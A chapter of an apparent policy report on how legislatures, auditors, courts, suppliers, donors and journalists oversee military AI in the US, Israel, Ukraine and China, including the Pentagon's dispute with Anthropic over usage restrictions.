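The officers who review targets rarely learn how often the software is wrong, but people outside the chain of command might. Parliaments, auditors, courts, software companies, foreign donors and reporters have each had some effect on military AI, or on military buying, in at least one of the four countries. They have mostly looked at what a system costs, who supplies it and whether it follows a policy, rather than how often it makes mistakes.

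### What Congress has to be told

The US Congress has the strongest formal powers of any outside body in the four countries. Three recent laws require the Pentagon to report to Congress on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

| Defence act for fiscal year | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
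| 2025 | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026 | Any waiver under the directive, with the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

According to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the Pentagon may put part of the yearly report in a classified annex. AGORA describes the same option for waivers. Members of the defence committees may therefore learn things they cannot repeat to voters or outside experts.

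All three duties concern autonomous weapons or the directive on them, so the Pentagon could comply with every one and never mention Maven.

Some members of Congress want to close this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calling this a "big change". The Senate committee's draft would require covered systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

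If the rule covered Maven, a record of that kind could have let an investigator look up, after Minab, which database entry put the school on the list and when anyone last checked it. But the Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the systems work, and the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Neither draft is law, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on the final bill in November.

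Congress can also question the companies. This became harder on 20 November 2026, when President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House before answering congressional inquiries and to withhold communications that it considers privileged. Companies that refuse could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). The White House says the order defends executive privilege against "congressional overreach". Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, had been planning to investigate Pentagon contracts.

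The order applies to all contractors, so it should cover Palantir, which probably knows a lot about how Maven handled the data on the Minab school. Courts may limit the order because executive privilege is far from absolute, but a lawsuit could take longer than the investigation it delays.

### What the auditors found

Congress's auditor, the GAO, can examine the Pentagon's files in more depth than most members of Congress can. A House committee requested GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for which auditors surveyed the whole department and interviewed officials. They found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI projects left out classified activities. Such an inventory probably includes repair tools but misses much of the targeting software. The public version of the audit also omits whatever the Pentagon considered sensitive.

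The Pentagon agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations, and GAO has since closed six of them. In the seventh, GAO asked the Pentagon to define who is responsible for what when its offices work together on AI. In August 2026 officials said they expected to finish this by April 2027, five years after the audit.

A closed recommendation can also mean less than it seems to. GAO recommended that the Pentagon plan how to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon wrote a roadmap but later stopped supporting the platform and adopted other tools, which GAO accepted as meeting the same need. GAO's decision was sensible, but the case shows how quickly the Pentagon can abandon a system under audit.

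Other GAO audits have looked at how the Pentagon buys and staffs AI. In 2023 the auditors found that it had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, Inside Defense reported. They also found that it had not assigned responsibility for defining its AI workforce, according to FEDweek. These findings are useful because an organisation that can't say who works on its AI will struggle to say who should fix it, but neither is a test of whether the software's output is correct.

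### Parliaments in Israel and Ukraine

The Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee oversees the IDF, mostly in closed sessions. The Knesset has held no known public inquiry into Gospel or Lavender. Committee members may have asked hard questions in private, but if so, the public cannot judge the answers. Israel's State Comptroller can also audit the military, but parts of his reports can stay secret on security grounds.

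Ukraine's parliament has had more visible success in checking military food purchases. In January 2023 the newspaper *ZN.UA* reported that the defence ministry was paying two or three times the shop price for some groceries, including eggs. A deputy defence minister resigned, and parliament then passed a law that made the ministry publish prices for many non-lethal purchases. No comparable parliamentary inquiry into Avengers or Delta is on record, although a mistake in either system can do far more harm than overpaying for food.

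### Courts and prosecutors

In 2006, long before Gospel existed, Israel's High Court ruled on the legality of the country's policy of targeted killings. It set conditions rather than banning them outright. The army must have well-founded information that the person is a lawful target, and after an attack it must hold an independent investigation into how accurately it identified him.

That last condition would catch the kind of mistake Lavender reportedly made if the army followed it for every marked man, which looks unlikely with thousands of strikes in a few weeks. No published judgment of the court is known to deal with Gospel or Lavender. A bereaved family would have trouble bringing a case about either system because they would first have to know that software had proposed the strike, and even reports to Israeli commanders did not always show where software had been used.

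Israel's Military Advocate General decides whether to prosecute soldiers. This is barely an outside check, since the advocate general is an officer and lawyers from the same corps advise on operations beforehand. The process can still produce results when other governments demand them. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen, several of them foreigners. Within days, the military's fact-finding body, which sends its findings to the advocate general, reported that officers had mistaken the aid workers for Hamas gunmen. The IDF dismissed two officers. There is no public evidence that AI played a part in the strike. The inquiry does show that the IDF can quickly reconstruct a mistaken identification, but the families of people on the Lavender list have seen no such inquiry.

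Ukrainian prosecutors have investigated drone purchases. In August 2025, the country's anti-corruption bureau and its specialised prosecutors announced that they had uncovered a scheme to buy drones and jamming equipment at inflated prices, with a member of parliament among the suspects. Overpricing is much easier to prove than flaws in a detection model. In China, the courts and the military's investigators answer to the Communist Party. They have punished senior officers for bribery in procurement, but they don't publish findings on how equipment performs.

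### What a supplier can see

How much a supplier can check depends on what it supplies and where the software runs. A cloud company that hosts an army's data knows how much storage the army uses and which services it has turned on, even if the company promises not to read the files. A company that licenses a language model can train it to refuse certain requests. A company whose software runs on the army's own servers may see nothing after delivery. Programs that the army wrote itself, such as Unit 8200's Gospel, have no outside supplier to question.

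Microsoft's dealings with Israel show how much a supplier's checks depend on what it can see. In May 2025, after protests by its employees, the company said that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft then reviewed its own business records, but not the customer's files. On 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

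Microsoft is the only outside body in the four countries known to have withdrawn a working AI service from a military unit because of how the unit used it. But it acted only after reporters told it where to look, and its other contracts with the Israeli military continued. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

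A licence gives a supplier even less protection once the customer has a copy of the software. Meta's terms for its freely downloadable Llama models once prohibited military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had nonetheless adapted one of them into a tool for handling military intelligence. Meta called this unauthorised, but it had no way to disable a model that had already been downloaded.

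### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, was over restrictions the supplier stated in advance. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two such uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When negotiations failed in late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a vendor's products out of its systems. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March.

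Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had acted illegally. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them, and could not state any basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news story on an Argentine site, quotes her decision.

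On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation made under a different law, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the legal question was what the company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

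The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and complained that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before the required review was complete.

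On 18 November the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November.

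Even a complete victory for Anthropic would probably not have changed how Maven proposes targets, because the two uses Anthropic refused do not include ranking targets for an officer.

### Should companies have a say at all?

The objection to supplier checks is that voters can remove a government that misuses force, but they can't remove a company's board. A government that buys a tool for lawful purposes should not have to ask the seller's permission in the middle of a war. Ukraine faced this problem in September 2022, when Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, refused its request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships.

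I think the objection is strong when a supplier changes or withdraws a product that soldiers already depend on, but much weaker when the customer knew the terms before signing. An army that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did when Google left Maven.

That same freedom makes suppliers a poor substitute for public oversight. When one company refuses, the work tends to go to another, and if the September ruling stands, other companies will have less reason to refuse. The former officials argue that no developer can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation.

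### Ukraine's foreign backers

Ukraine depends unusually heavily on foreign governments and companies. CSIS lists Palantir's analytical tools, Starlink and Microsoft's cloud among the technologies Ukraine received through foreign assistance, and Delta includes data from allies. This gives Ukraine's backers considerable leverage. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to press Kyiv towards negotiations.

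The backers have rarely used this leverage to examine how software performs. American inspectors do check donated equipment, but mainly by counting it. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive items that needed special monitoring, such as portable missiles and night-vision goggles. Inspectors can account for a launcher by reading its serial number, but they have no similar way to find out how often a detection model has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

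The American government may not have been collecting regular reports on how American drones donated to Ukraine performed. CSIS recommended a "structured feedback system" to give manufacturers this information so that they could improve their products faster. The recommendation suggests that no such system existed at the time. Donors who hope to learn from Ukraine's experience have reason to want good data on its AI, but little reason to slow it down.

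European influence has worked better. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that put the anti-corruption bureau and its prosecutors under the control of the prosecutor general, a political appointee. Ukrainians protested in the streets, EU officials objected, and parliament reversed the law nine days after passing it, restoring the agencies' independence. Two days later, the agencies announced the drone case. European governments thus helped protect the people who check military purchases, without inspecting any purchases themselves. No publicly known condition on aid requires Ukraine to reveal Avengers' false alarm rate.

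### Leaks in Israel

In Israel, most of the independent evidence about targeting software has come from soldiers and officers who talked to reporters. Their accounts of Lavender led the IDF to publish its own description of the database, and the reporting on Unit 8200's phone recordings led to Microsoft's decision.

Journalists in Israel work under a military censor, who can ban an article or remove parts of it. According to +972 Magazine, the censor banned 1,635 articles in 2024 and partly redacted another 6,265, a total of about 21 a day. The reports on Lavender were still published. The censor may have seen no harm in them, or may have thought it pointless to ban a story that the foreign press was also about to publish.

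Leaks are a limited form of oversight because they come late, the sources choose what to reveal, and outsiders cannot ask for the rest of the file. An auditor who doubted the 90 per cent accuracy figure for Lavender could demand the sample and recheck it, but newspaper readers can only decide whether to believe the officer.

### Procurement notices in China

In China, procurement notices provide much of the information about military AI that audits, lawsuits and leaks provide elsewhere. CSET calls the PLA's requests "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities in space, cyber operations and psychological warfare. The PLA is probably this open because it wants help from commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry, which cannot bid for work they haven't heard of. It has some reason to keep publishing the notices as long as it wants new suppliers.

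China may be closing this kind of source, but the evidence is mixed. In the spring of 2023, the main Chinese database of academic papers cut foreign universities off from part of its collection. That May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had restricted foreign access to several data sources, partly because American think tanks were using them to write about sensitive subjects. Yet the notices that CSET collected date from 2023 and 2024, mostly after those restrictions began. The requests among them have since gone offline. The PLA might have removed them because foreigners were reading them, or a website might delete old tenders routinely. A fall in the number of new notices would be better evidence that China is closing the source, but nobody has published a count that runs into 2026.

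Procurement notices show what the PLA wanted and sometimes what it paid, but not what happened afterward. Grantland and colleagues quote a Brookings report's conclusion that outsiders cannot assess the maturity of China's military AI "with high confidence".

### Is support work easier to check?

One argument for starting with support functions is that outsiders can follow them more easily, because a maintenance depot has fewer secrets than a targeting cell. American audits give this some support. In December 2022, GAO reported that the armed services had made limited progress on predictive maintenance since Pentagon policies called for it in 2002 and 2007, and that they did not consistently track the results. No public audit covers Maven's targeting in as much detail.

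Although the auditors could enter the workshops, they could not learn how well the tools worked because the services had not measured it. The JAIC's helicopter project is hard to judge for the same reason. GAO also publishes how often each type of aircraft is fit to fly, but a rise in that figure might come from the software, a delivery of spare parts or pilots flying less.

Spending records have similar limits. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Outsiders can't tell from that total how much computing will go to supply forecasts and how much to target lists. The administration also wants the money approved through a special budget procedure, outside the annual process in which the appropriations committees examine spending. House appropriators called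 that approach "risky and uncoordinated".

The Defense Department failed every annual financial audit from 2018 to 2025, so even its financial totals may be unreliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at several agencies said they found AI costs hard to understand. That review covered 13 purchases and included the Defense Department, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

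Secrecy also affects support work. Manufacturers often withhold technical data on the equipment they sell, so the military may lack what it needs to make a repair. The House and Senate defence bills for 2027 include "right to repair" provisions to change this, but the chairman of the House committee doubts that major reforms will survive the negotiations. If the military cannot get this data, an auditor will also have trouble checking a model trained on it.

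Less secrecy makes scrutiny possible, but somebody still has to care enough to do it. Israel looks like an exception to the argument because the public knows far more about Gospel and Lavender than about any Israeli maintenance software, although the targeting systems are surely more secret. Soldiers do not risk prosecution to tell reporters about software that forecasts demand for spare parts, and few editors would print the story. In Ukraine, the law made the price of food public but not the price of weapons, as the argument predicts. But the ministry also publishes Delta's verified hits and an accuracy figure for Avengers, and it publishes nothing comparable about AI in its depots.

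China is the hardest case for the argument, because its logistics system is plainly support work and yet outsiders can check almost none of it. The military's auditors report to the Central Military Commission, which also commands the forces they audit. China's 2019 defence white paper divided military spending into three items, one of which combined training and maintenance. No public record shows how ready the PLA's lorries are, what its depots have spent on software or how often a unit has run short of fuel because a forecast was wrong. State newspapers report on the public warehouses and the Xueyu ordering app, and describe both as successes.
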